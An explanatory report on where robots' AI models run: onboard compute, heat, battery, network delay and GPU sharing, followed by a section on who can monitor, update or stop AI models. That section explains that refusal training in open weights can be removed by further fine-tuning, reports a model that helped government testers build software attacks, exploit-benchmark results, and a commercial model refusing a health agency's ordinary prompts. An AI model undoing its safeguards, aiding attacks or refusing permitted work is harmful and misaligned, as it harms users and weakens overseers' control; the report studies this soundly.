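A robot's torso may have about half a square metre of surface. In still air, it loses roughly 5 W for each degree it is warmer than the room. A Thor running at 130 W would therefore make a sealed torso 26 °C warmer than the room, before counting heat from the motors and battery. Batteries also wear out faster when they are hot. A 1.3 kW GPU would make the torso 260 °C warmer than the room, so the robot would need another way to lose heat.

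Fans help a lot. To remove 130 W with air that warms by 15 °C, a robot needs about 7 litres of air per second, which a small fan can supply. A 1.3 kW GPU needs 72 litres per second, about as much as three bathroom extractor fans move. A robot could move that much air, but it would need a heavy heat sink or liquid loop, and large openings that let in dust and water.

A computer that gets too hot slows itself down. Grover and colleagues cite a loss of up to 60% of a computer's initial speed when several kinds of processor run at once. With a 60% loss, a computer that needed 144 milliseconds per action chunk when cold would need 360. A robot might therefore pass a short test and start making jerky movements an hour later, with the same model and task.

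### A test of onboard computers on three robots

Pohland and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, measured in March 2026 how the choice of computer affects what a robot can do. They used three robots:

- Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with one arm
- TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled robot with cameras but no arm
- a pair of SO-101 arms, which cost about $300 each

They ran the robots' models on Thor and on two versions of its predecessor, the Jetson Orin: the AGX with 32 GB of memory and the Nano with 8 GB. For comparison, they ran the tasks on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, over a fast network connection. They repeated each task 20 times.

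TurtleBot mapped a laboratory and labelled the objects on the map. In another task, it had to turn a corner and avoid an obstacle that was not on its map. Stretch had to find out whether the laboratory door had been left open. The SO-101 arms, controlled by π0.5, had to pick up a roll of tape, pass it from one arm to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds.

| | A100 | Thor | Orin AGX | Orin Nano |
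|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to map 30 seconds of video, relative to A100 | 1 | 1.59 | 4.83 | Not run |
| Time to answer the question about the door | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s | Not run |
| Obstacle avoided | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Time to produce an action chunk | 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms | Not run |
| Tape task completed | 80% | 80% | 30% | Not run |

The tape task shows the effect of late output most clearly. Pohland and colleagues had expected π0.5 to need a delay of no more than 100 to 200 milliseconds, but the Orin AGX took more than twice that. The arms stopped and started as they ran out of movements to carry out. Most failures happened while the arms were picking up the tape or passing it over, when an error of a few centimetres was enough to miss or drop it.

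The Orin Nano updated the obstacle map about as quickly on average as the other computers, but some updates took up to half a second, and those delays caused the collisions. A slower-moving robot could have avoided the collisions, but it would have done less work.

The smaller computers don't have enough memory for a robot that has to do all these jobs. Together, the models and the operating system needed about 50 GB, not counting DreamZero, a video-generating model that takes more than 120 GB by itself. The Orin AGX could run any of the other models separately, but switching between them takes many seconds, which is too slow in the middle of a task.

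Pohland and colleagues conclude that robots need more powerful GPUs than they usually carry. This is a fair conclusion for the Orin, but the Thor did as well as the A100 on the tape and obstacle tasks. The Thor took longer to map and to answer questions, which would matter mainly in places that change quickly or where a person is waiting.

### What 20 trials can show

On the tape task, Thor succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and the Orin AGX in 6 of 20. This difference is unlikely to be luck, because one at least this large would occur less than 4 times in 1,000 if the two computers were equally good. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, at 56% to 94% for Thor and 12% to 54% for the Orin.

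The identical scores for Thor and the A100 are weaker evidence because each computer had only 20 trials. At 95% confidence, either could still be better by up to about 25 percentage points.

Twenty trials are also too few to estimate the rate of rare accidents well. A robot that avoids an obstacle 20 times out of 20 could still hit it about once in every seven attempts. A tester would need about 300 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%, and even a 1% rate could be far too high for a robot that works near people.

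More trials of the same task wouldn't show how other tasks respond to delay. A robot that folds towels can probably tolerate more delay than one that catches parts on a conveyor belt.

### How much battery life the computer costs

Pohland and colleagues measured the power each onboard computer drew at the socket, then estimated how it would affect the battery life of a Stretch 3 robot. The robot has a 216 watt-hour battery, a tenth of the size of a humanoid's, and its motors and sensors draw only about 30 W. If a 6 W Raspberry Pi sent the data to a computer elsewhere, the battery would last six hours. With the most demanding task running onboard, the battery would drain up to 160% faster, which implies a computer drawing about 64 W and a runtime of 2.3 hours.

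The effect would be much smaller on a humanoid. With a 2 kWh battery and a body that draws 300 W, replacing the 64 W computer with a Raspberry Pi would lengthen the runtime from 5.5 to 6.5 hours (19%). Saving battery power is therefore a strong reason to offload computation from a small wheeled robot, but a fairly weak one for a humanoid.

A faster computer doesn't necessarily shorten a robot's battery life. Thor drew slightly more power than the Orin AGX but produced action chunks three times as fast, so each chunk took less than half as much energy.

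### Why robot models are small

Hardware and data both help keep most leading robot models between 5 and 14 billion parameters, but hardware limits some parts of the system more than others.

The hardware limit is tight for the part that produces movements. The version of π0.5 that Pohland and colleagues tested has just over 3 billion parameters and took 144 milliseconds on Thor. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 14 billion parameters would take about 600 milliseconds.

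A planning model has more time. The 4-bit weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 50 GB, which Thor can read in 0.18 seconds. At Thor's peak speed, processing 1,000 tokens of images and instructions takes another 0.19 seconds. Even at half these speeds, Thor could produce one output per second, which is fast enough for planning. If the model had to write 20 tokens of reasoning first, though, it would need at least four seconds. Onboard hardware can therefore run a planner several times as large as today's, as long as its output is short.

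Robot models offloaded to remote GPUs are also small, which suggests that onboard hardware isn't the only limit on model size. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has 5 billion parameters, although the H100 it runs on has 12 times Thor's memory bandwidth and could run a much larger model. The delay and cost of using remote GPUs may be part of the reason, but a shortage of training data is probably a bigger one.

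People have to record movements to train a robot model, whereas language models learn from text that already exists. Figure trained the original Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling robots remotely. At 200 commands per second, that is 360 million commands, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The smaller amount was enough for Helix because its planning model had already been trained on images and text from the internet.

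Figure has since tested the effect of training on more data. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that robots using Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes they had never entered. A version that hadn't been trained on Figure's collection of human behaviour data completed 9%. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

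This is good evidence that data limited performance, because the two versions had the same design and the same recordings of the three tasks. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the weaker version started from random weights, whereas the previous Helix started from a model that had already learned from images and text. That would have been a stronger starting point. Figure also ran the test itself.

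Human behaviour is much easier to record than robot movements. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes, to collect first-person video of people. Figure says it now gathers 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it takes about 14 minutes to collect as many hours as the company used for the first Helix. Video doesn't record how hard a person grips a cup or which motor commands would make a robot copy the movement, so an hour of it is probably less useful than an hour of robot data.

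As data become less scarce, hardware may become the main limit. Chiam and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger robot models will improve as reliably as larger language models have.

### Robots that run everything onboard

Figure gives the most detailed account of a humanoid that runs its models onboard. Each robot in the original Helix demonstrations had two low-power GPUs, one for the planning model and one for the movement model. The system controlled 35 joints and other movable parts of the upper body, including individual fingers. Two robots using the same model weights put away groceries together, although neither had handled the items in training.

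Helix 02 also controls the legs. Figure trained its balance model on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, using over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The model replaced about 109,500 lines of handwritten code. In a four-minute demonstration, a robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it, making 61 separate movements without help. Figure gives no success rate for this task. If each movement worked 99% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from errors, it would complete all 61 in about 54% of attempts.

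Figure says that perception, movement and reasoning run onboard Figure 03 in real time. Helix 2.5's 56% success rate is probably a better guide than the dishwasher video to how reliable such a robot is in an unfamiliar home.

Google also has an onboard VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls two-armed robots without a network connection. Shaw and colleagues' low-cost robot uses an Orin Nano to navigate and pick up objects that it recognises with its camera. Few of the models that Pohland and colleagues tested would fit on that computer, so running everything onboard can mean using a much simpler set of models.

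NVIDIA plans to sell a smaller version of Thor, the T3000, in early 2027. 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026) reports that it will have about half the size and power use of the current module, with the same memory bandwidth. NVIDIA says it will run robot models about as fast, which is plausible for models that depend mostly on bandwidth. But it will have only 32 GB of memory, a quarter of the current module's, so the full set of models in Pohland and colleagues' test wouldn't fit without compression. Some robot makers, including UBTech and Agile Robots, have already cut their software's memory use by 15 GB to move from 64 GB Orin modules to 32 GB ones.

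## Running a robot's model over a network

A robot that sends its camera images to a GPU elsewhere doesn't have to carry, power or cool that GPU, so it can use a much larger model. But the images and movement commands have to cross a network, which adds delay and sometimes fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long and how steady the delay is, and on how many robots can share the GPU.

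### The delay from camera to movement

The time between an event in front of the camera and the robot's response is:

total delay = capture + compression + wireless upload + wide-area link + waiting for a GPU + computing + return

If the model runs onboard, only capture and computing remain. The table compares four arrangements for π0.5, the model that controlled the robot arms in the tape task. Pohland and colleagues measured the computing times. The link speeds come from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which estimates how fast robot models run on different hardware. The table assumes that the cameras take 30 images per second, each request carries 3.3 megabits of images, and compressing and unpacking them takes 10 milliseconds.

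| Delay in milliseconds | Thor on the robot | A100 in the building, Wi-Fi 6 | A100 in a nearby data centre, 5G | A100 in a distant data centre, 5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture (average) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Compression and unpacking | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wireless upload | 0 | 9 | 52 | 52 |
| Wide-area link, both ways | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Computing | 144 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wireless return | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
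| Total | 161 | 100 | 169 | 349 |

The A100 in the building is fastest because it saves 84 milliseconds of computing and adds only 23 milliseconds for compression and transmission. Over 5G, the nearby data centre is only about as fast as Thor, mainly because mobile networks upload much more slowly than they download. The table also assumes that the GPU is free. If it has just started on another robot's request, waiting for it to finish can add as much as 60 milliseconds.

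*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* similarly concludes that a server outperforms an onboard Thor unless the robot has only a 4G connection or the data centre is far away. Its calculations probably overstate Thor's speed. They give 53 milliseconds for the model π0, assuming that the chip reaches its peak speeds. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) reports 156 milliseconds for the same model on a Thor limited to 70 W.

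### Why variation does more harm than the average

A robot can allow for a delay that it knows in advance. If every response takes 100 milliseconds, the software can work out where the arm will be by then and plan from that position. It can't do this if the next response might take 30 milliseconds or 200. The Next Web's *Your robot can’t be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already* cites studies of remotely operated robots in which a steady 100 milliseconds was workable, but a delay that varied between 30 and 200 made movements jerky. It proposes this rule for when a robot can rely on a link:

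average delay + safety factor × standard deviation ≤ time allowed

On a shared wireless network, the standard deviation of the delay, which measures how much it varies, can matter more than the average. Pohland and colleagues had several devices each send 50 megabits per second over Wi-Fi, as a robot might, and measured the round-trip delay for another device. As they added senders, the average rose to almost 25 milliseconds and the standard deviation to as much as 50. With a safety factor of 2, which adds two standard deviations to the average, a robot on that network would have to allow for a delay of about 125 milliseconds, five times the average.

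Software can remove variation in delay by making every response as slow as the slowest. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) added idle time so that every delay lasted exactly 267 milliseconds. Its model took about 170 milliseconds per calculation, and on the same hardware the delay seldom varied by more than one 33-millisecond control step. Delays over a busy network vary much more, so the same method would need a longer pause.

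Physical Intelligence, which runs some of its robots on the cloud company Modal's GPUs, also had to deal with variation in network delay. Most internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, which responds to a missing piece of data by holding back everything sent after it until the sender has sent it again. An old image that is of little use to a robot can therefore hold up the newer ones it needs. The two companies built a connection on QUIC, a newer protocol that can avoid many of these delays, and placed the GPUs in regions near the robots. Modal (2026) says the network adds only 10 to 15 milliseconds, but it sells the service and gives no figure for the variation.

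### How much delay action chunks can hide

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, tested how much network delay action chunks can hide. They used real-time chunking, which fits each new chunk to the movements already under way. Two robot arms controlled by π0.5 did six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle and plugging in a network cable. Computing took 97 milliseconds and the local network took 10 to 20. The researchers then added another 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay.

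With real-time chunking, the robot got as much done per minute with the extra 200 milliseconds of delay as without it. When the robot paused to wait for each chunk, it got less done as the delay grew. A third method, which averaged overlapping chunks, made the arms shake enough to trigger their protective stop with either added delay.

The technique tolerates only a limited delay, because the software cannot change the movements that the robot will make before the new chunk arrives. Black and colleagues' method allows a delay of at most half a chunk. Their chunks contained 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, so the limit was 500 milliseconds. The software also fixes enough movements to cover the longest recent delay, so one slow response makes the robot react more slowly to new images for several chunks, even if the link recovers at once.

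Black and colleagues added fixed delays, so their result is weak evidence of how a robot would perform over an erratic network. Most of the objects also stayed where they were until the robot moved them. A robot with an unbroken supply of movements can still reach smoothly for a cup that has been moved. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) also distinguishes keeping a robot moving from completing its task.

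Pohland and colleagues tested a varying delay, averaging 10 milliseconds in each direction with a standard deviation of 15. With π0.5 running on a DGX Spark, success on the tape task fell from 80% (16 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20). It returned to 80% when they replaced the Spark with a faster A100. This recovery is plausible, since a faster GPU can save more time than the network adds, but chance alone would produce a gap of two or more successes over half the time.

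The obstacle test gives somewhat stronger evidence. With the same added delay, the robot avoided the obstacle in 80% of trials, compared with 100% without it. If the delay made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

### The cost of sending video

The three cameras in the tape task produced about 660 megabits of raw video per second, which lossless compression reduced to about 100 megabits. The Wi-Fi 6 link in the delay table can upload 560 megabits per second, enough for five such robots, but the 5G link can upload only 80, which is too little for one.

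Stronger compression can discard detail the model needs. Pohland and colleagues compressed the video to 12 and then 6.5 megabits per second. They report that compression lowered performance by nearly 20% in both the tape task and a mapping task.

The mapping software identified 59 objects in the laboratory from 15 full-size images per second. With 5 images per second, it found 90% of them using about a third of the data. When the data was cut by more than 90%, using smaller images worked better than using fewer. The software found 81% of the objects with 15 small images per second, but only 71% with one full-size image per second.

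Many robots could avoid much of this traffic. π0.5 uses only the latest image from each camera, so a robot that requests a chunk every 400 milliseconds needs to send 2.5 sets of images per second. At 3.3 megabits per set, that is about 8 megabits per second with no loss of detail. The real figure would be somewhat higher because separate images compress less well than video.

### Sharing one GPU among many robots

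A robot spends much of its time carrying out movements it has already received, so a remote GPU can serve other robots in between, or process several robots' requests together. Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 produced an action chunk for one robot in 63 milliseconds and chunks for four robots in 158 milliseconds. A Thor takes 144 milliseconds for one robot, so the A100 served four robots almost as fast as four separate Thors would have, not counting network delay.

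The time saved by sharing depends on the model. A language model that plans the robot's next step took 1.22 seconds for one request and 1.37 seconds for four. A model that divides images into objects took four times as long for four images as for one, so sharing saved no time.

Programs that share a GPU can also slow each other down. When π0.5 shared the A100 with mapping software, its computing time rose by 75% or 230%, depending on how the GPU divided its time between them. Reserving 90% of the GPU for π0.5 reduced the increase to 3%, but the mapping software then took 261% longer to process each image.

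Adamopoulos and colleagues designed software called Robion to share a GPU among robots more efficiently. Many VLAs have one part that interprets images and instructions, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and another that produces movements and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Robion runs the first part for some robots while it runs the second for others. On an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory, it served an average of 20 robots across four models. At least 98% of responses arrived as quickly as a Thor running at 70 W on the robot would have produced them.

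Adamopoulos and colleagues calculate that twenty Thor kits, at about $110,000, cost about 6.8 times as much as the GPU, at about $16,000. This comparison leaves out the rest of the server, the wireless network and the small computer that each robot still needs. The robots were simulated, with an assumed delay for Wi-Fi 7. Each robot sent two requests per second, so a 2% failure rate means one late response every 25 seconds on average. A late response wouldn't affect a robot with enough movements already queued, but it might disrupt delicate work.

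### Seven robots on one B300

Chiam and colleagues tested a much larger model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters. It generates a short video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. Pohland and colleagues found that one calculation took 19.3 seconds on a Thor and 6.2 seconds on an A100, both far too slow to control a robot well.

Chiam and colleagues ran it on a B300 with 4-bit weights and other shortcuts. Models of this kind normally refine their video over several steps, but the test used only one. NVIDIA has a version retrained to work with a single step. Chiam and colleagues didn't do that retraining, and they say they haven't validated how well the model would perform tasks.

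Each calculation gives the robot 1.6 seconds of movement, and the robot stops if the next result takes longer than that to arrive. With seven robots sharing the GPU, which was the maximum, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds and none missed the 1.6-second limit. The GPU served the robots one at a time, so each calculation probably took about 0.2 seconds, and eight would have taken the full 1.6 seconds.

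The test's 1.16 seconds includes an assumed network round trip of 10 milliseconds, as if the GPU were in the same building. A steady 200 milliseconds would raise the total to 1.35 seconds, still within the limit for this model. The age of the images is a bigger problem. If the robot requests each chunk as it starts the previous one, the images used for the new chunk are 1.6 seconds old when the robot begins it and 3.2 seconds old when it finishes. An object moving at 20 cm per second would travel 64 cm in those 3.2 seconds.

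### Why DreamZero gains nothing from batching

Batching helps when a chip spends more time fetching weights than calculating with them. DreamZero processes thousands of video tokens for a single robot, so the chip already does plenty of arithmetic with each weight it fetches. Adding a second robot to the batch doubles the work and the time.

A VLA handles far fewer tokens. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* calculates that the part of π0 that produces movements does 54 operations per byte fetched from memory, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The H100 can therefore use each fetch to serve several robots in little more time than it takes to serve one. But the parts of π0 that interpret images and language do 321 and 543 operations per byte, so one robot is enough to keep an H100 busy while they run.

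Chiam and colleagues expect a VLA's output to grow almost in proportion to the number of robots in a batch, but on Pohland and colleagues' A100, processing four requests together was only 1.6 times as fast as processing them one after another. Newer GPUs may gain more from batching because they have more arithmetic speed relative to their memory bandwidth.

### When sharing saves chips and money

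Offloading also affects how many chips the industry has to make. Chiam and colleagues estimate that once a shared data-centre GPU serves about seven robots, it needs a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot than onboard computers do. For memory, the break-even point is about five robots. A B300 running DreamZero serves seven robots, which only just reaches the break-even point for silicon, while a GPU running smaller VLAs could serve well over seven.

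The break-even points assume that every robot would otherwise carry a Thor. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a Thor has about a fourteenth of a B300's computing power, so it would need nearly 3 seconds for a DreamZero calculation that must finish in 1.6 seconds. A company that wants to use DreamZero therefore has to offload it, even if that saves no chips. A robot running a small VLA, however, may not need Thor's 128 GB of memory. If each robot carried a computer with 32 GB, the break-even point for memory would rise to about 20 robots per GPU.

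Renting can cost less than buying for robots that work short hours. If 56 robots shared eight B300s at Runpod's price of $71.92 an hour, each robot's share would be $1.28 an hour. A $5,499 Thor kit costs as much as about 4,300 hours of rental at that rate, or roughly two years of eight-hour working days. A robot that works around the clock would use that many hours in six months.

Offloading DreamZero moves most of the power draw from the robot's battery to a socket, but it doesn't save electricity overall. Seven robots sharing a GPU that draws 1.3 kW account for about 190 W each, and each robot still needs 20 to 30 W for its cameras and wireless link. Thor draws at most 130 W.

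### Onboard, offloaded or split

Developers disagree about which of these arrangements to build. Figure and Google have built systems that run entirely onboard. NVIDIA, which sells Jetson computers, recommends onboard computing to robotics startups because it avoids recurring cloud bills, network delay and dependence on a connection.

Physical Intelligence runs models remotely because it wants one model to work on many companies' robots. In October 2026, it opened a test version of a service that runs customers' adapted models remotely, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*. Remote GPUs also let its engineers try models too large for the GPUs attached to its robots, and let them add robots in a new city without shipping computers there. But the company's standard arrangement is still a GPU attached to each robot, according to Modal, which says this is reliable and easier to debug.

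Chiam and colleagues expect many robots to eventually rely on a data centre for planning and handle fast movements and safety themselves. Planning suits a remote GPU because the robot can keep following its last plan while it waits for a new one. They expect smaller companies such as Dyna and Sunday to start with onboard models, because these companies' robots do a narrow range of jobs in controlled places.

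Splitting the model between a server and the robot only helps if the robot's part can keep working while it waits for the server. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* considers a simpler arrangement in which a server interprets the images and the robot then calculates the movements. The robot must download about 15 MB of intermediate results each time, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. The paper finds that this arrangement is slower over any wireless link than running the whole model on Thor.

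That conclusion depends on the optimistic estimate of Thor's speed. If every part of π0 takes three times as long on Thor as the analysis assumes, in line with the 156 milliseconds that Adamopoulos and colleagues report, the split takes about 127 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and is faster than Thor alone. Over 5G, the split is still slower than Thor alone. Running the whole model on the server remains faster than both options over either network.

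*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tested a way to split the work between a remote GPU and a computer beside the robot that was designed to tolerate delay. The GPU ran a model with 7 billion parameters, while the nearby computer processed new images and produced the movements. A robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. In half the trials, the researchers moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. They compared the split with VLASH, another method of reducing the effects of delay.

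| Successes in 10 trials | No added delay | 400 ms added | 1,000 ms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split design, target still | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| VLASH, target still | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Split design, target moved | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| VLASH, target moved | 9 | 3 | 0 |

At 1,000 milliseconds, the difference is too large to be luck, even with ten trials. The test supports the design, but it does not show that a battery-powered robot could carry the hardware needed to run the local half, because the local computer had an RTX 5080, a desktop GPU that can draw several hundred watts.

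### Smart, fast and untethered

The Next Web describes the choice as an "embodied trilemma". A robot can be smart (able to reason like a leading model), fast (able to respond within a strict deadline) and free (able to work without a network), but a single computer can provide only two of the three. A small onboard model is fast and free, while a large model in a data centre is smart and fast but needs a connection. The Next Web proposes using different computers for different jobs. Perception stays onboard, as do balance and emergency stops, which need a response within 1 to 10 milliseconds. Planning, which can take 1 to 10 seconds, can run in a data centre.

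This is good advice for a humanoid, but the trilemma is less strict than The Next Web suggests. Its example of a robot that is smart and free but slow occasionally queries a large model in the cloud. That robot loses its best reasoning when the network fails, so it is free only in the sense that it can keep operating without a connection. A better example would be a robot with a large, slow planning model onboard.

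It is also doubtful that a model in a data centre can be both smart and fast. In the benchmark run on B300 GPUs, Kimi K3 took 1.69 seconds to produce its first token, which is far too long to keep a robot balanced even without network delay. Today's largest models are slow wherever they run. The models that control robots quickly from a data centre are much smaller, and several of them also fit on a Thor.

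The trilemma also depends on the size of the robot. K3 needs a 14 kW server, which a humanoid's battery couldn't run for even ten minutes. A large tractor has an engine of 150 kW or more, so it could power the server and plan with K3 in a field with no signal, if the server survived the dust and vibration.

The limit applies to a robot with a small battery if "smart" means as capable as the best current model. The hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking, so a robot that only sorts parcels may eventually have all three.

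### When the link fails

When a robot that depends on a remote model loses its connection, it has at most one second of movements left with chunks like those in Black and colleagues' tests, or 1.6 seconds with DreamZero. The onboard computer has to notice the failure and make the robot safe before those movements run out.

Chiam and colleagues list three safeguards. The robot and the server can exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat, so the robot notices when it stops. A timer called a watchdog can switch the robot to a simple onboard controller if a response is late. The robot can also reject movements calculated from images that are too old, which matters when a link recovers and delivers a backlog of outdated commands.

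What a robot does after losing its connection depends on its body and its job. An arm fixed to a table can usually hold its position. A humanoid can't freeze in mid-step, so its balance model has to run onboard. It may also need to put down whatever it is carrying. A mobile robot has to keep detecting obstacles at least until it stops. In a home or a factory, people may also need it to move out of a doorway before it waits for the connection to return.

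An underwater robot without a cable has no practical way to send live video to a data centre, because seawater blocks most radio signals. The Next Web describes underwater robots that detect and track objects with an onboard computer and send information to a large cloud model only after surfacing or through a relay. The cloud model helps with the mission and with coordinating several robots, but it never directly controls their movements.

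Robots that compute onboard can still depend on a network connection for help with unusual situations. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some first sent the company's remote staff a request for confirmation. The surge of requests delayed replies, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

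## What an operator can monitor, update and switch off

When a robot relies on a remote model, the company running the server can record the robot's camera images, replace its model or stop serving it. Running the model onboard moves most of that control to the robot's owner. Control over a model consists of five separate powers: deciding who may use it, seeing how they use it, changing it, stopping it, and keeping others from copying its weights.

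Four parties can have the power to monitor, update or switch off an AI system: the developer that trained the model, the host that runs computers for others, the owner of the hardware, and the user. One company often has several of these roles. Google, for instance, develops and hosts Gemini.

| Where the model runs | Who decides on users | Who sees the use | Who can change it | Who can stop it | Who guards the weights |
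|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer | Developer, usually the host too | Developer | Developer or host | Developer and host |
| Closed model on a customer's machine | Customer, within a contract | Customer | Developer trains new versions, customer installs them | Customer | Customer, helped by encryption |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Whoever has a copy and the hardware | Owner of the hardware | Anyone with a copy | Owner of the hardware, for that copy only | Nobody |
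| Connected robot | Owner, often the maker too | Owner and maker | Maker | Maker, owner or a person nearby | Maker, if the model runs on its server |
| Disconnected robot | Owner | Owner | Owner, unless the maker has locked the software | Owner or a person nearby | Owner, helped by encryption |

A user who owns neither the model nor the machine controls little beyond what they ask, but the developer of a hosted service can close an account, check every request with a filter and replace the model overnight.

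### A closed model on a customer's machine

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) produced an unusually detailed record of what a developer can still do after handing over a closed model. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk. A department official warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

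The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts to Claude Gov, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The only limits on the department's use of the model were therefore contractual.

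The customer, however, could stop using the model quickly. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of War allowed up to 180 days for removal. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer.

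Anthropic keeps some influence through new versions. A Claude model doesn't change after delivery, so an update means training a new model and replacing the old one. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on this influence on September 25, when it voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Claude under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use old versions forever.

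The two courts reached different results, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. The developer cannot control a copy after delivering it but still decides what goes into the next one. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. These tests would reveal a model that refuses ordinary work, but they could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

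Training also affects what a model will do after the developer has lost contact with it. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a set of 96 files of about 17 GB each. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting Moonshot, and can give copies to others. The copies would still work if Moonshot deleted the originals. A developer can't build a reliable off switch into the files, because they contain only numbers. The software that loads them is also public, so a user could delete any code that checks with the developer first.

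Other people have already published modified versions of K3. One is QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which compresses the model's experts to 2.5 bits per weight and fits on one server with eight H200 GPUs.

Updates are voluntary for the same reason. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% with K3 to 8.3% with its successor, K3.1 Pro. People who downloaded K3 get the improvement only if they download the new model, and someone who prefers K3 for a harmful purpose can keep it.

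### Safeguards that still work after download

The most common safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, is weak once the weights are public, because the owner can undo the refusals by training the model a little more on examples of compliance. Attackers may not even need to do this with K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped without objection when British and American government testers asked it to develop attacks on software.

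Removing dangerous knowledge before release is more durable, because the user has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts. But they could use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a user who already has the right documents.

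A licence also remains in force after someone downloads the weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes K3's licence as restrictive. The licence can influence a company that Moonshot could sue, but it has little effect on an anonymous criminal.

Because K3 is so large, few people for now own a machine that can run it, and most users have to rent one or buy access from a hosting company. The company can close their accounts, and if it runs the model for them, it can also filter their requests. This protection weakens as smaller models become more capable, and it doesn't affect governments or large criminal groups that can buy their own servers.

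Developers can also delay publishing the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. Until it published them, it could still change or withdraw the model if users found a serious problem.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

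It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To solve a task, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts, with the program's usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
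| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of what remained, since a model that can find and fix a bug already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3. It therefore probably kept whatever hacking skill K3 had.

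The scores help compare these four models but are weak evidence of success against real targets. On ExploitBench, a harder test, K3 did not run its own code in any of its 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20 successes, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

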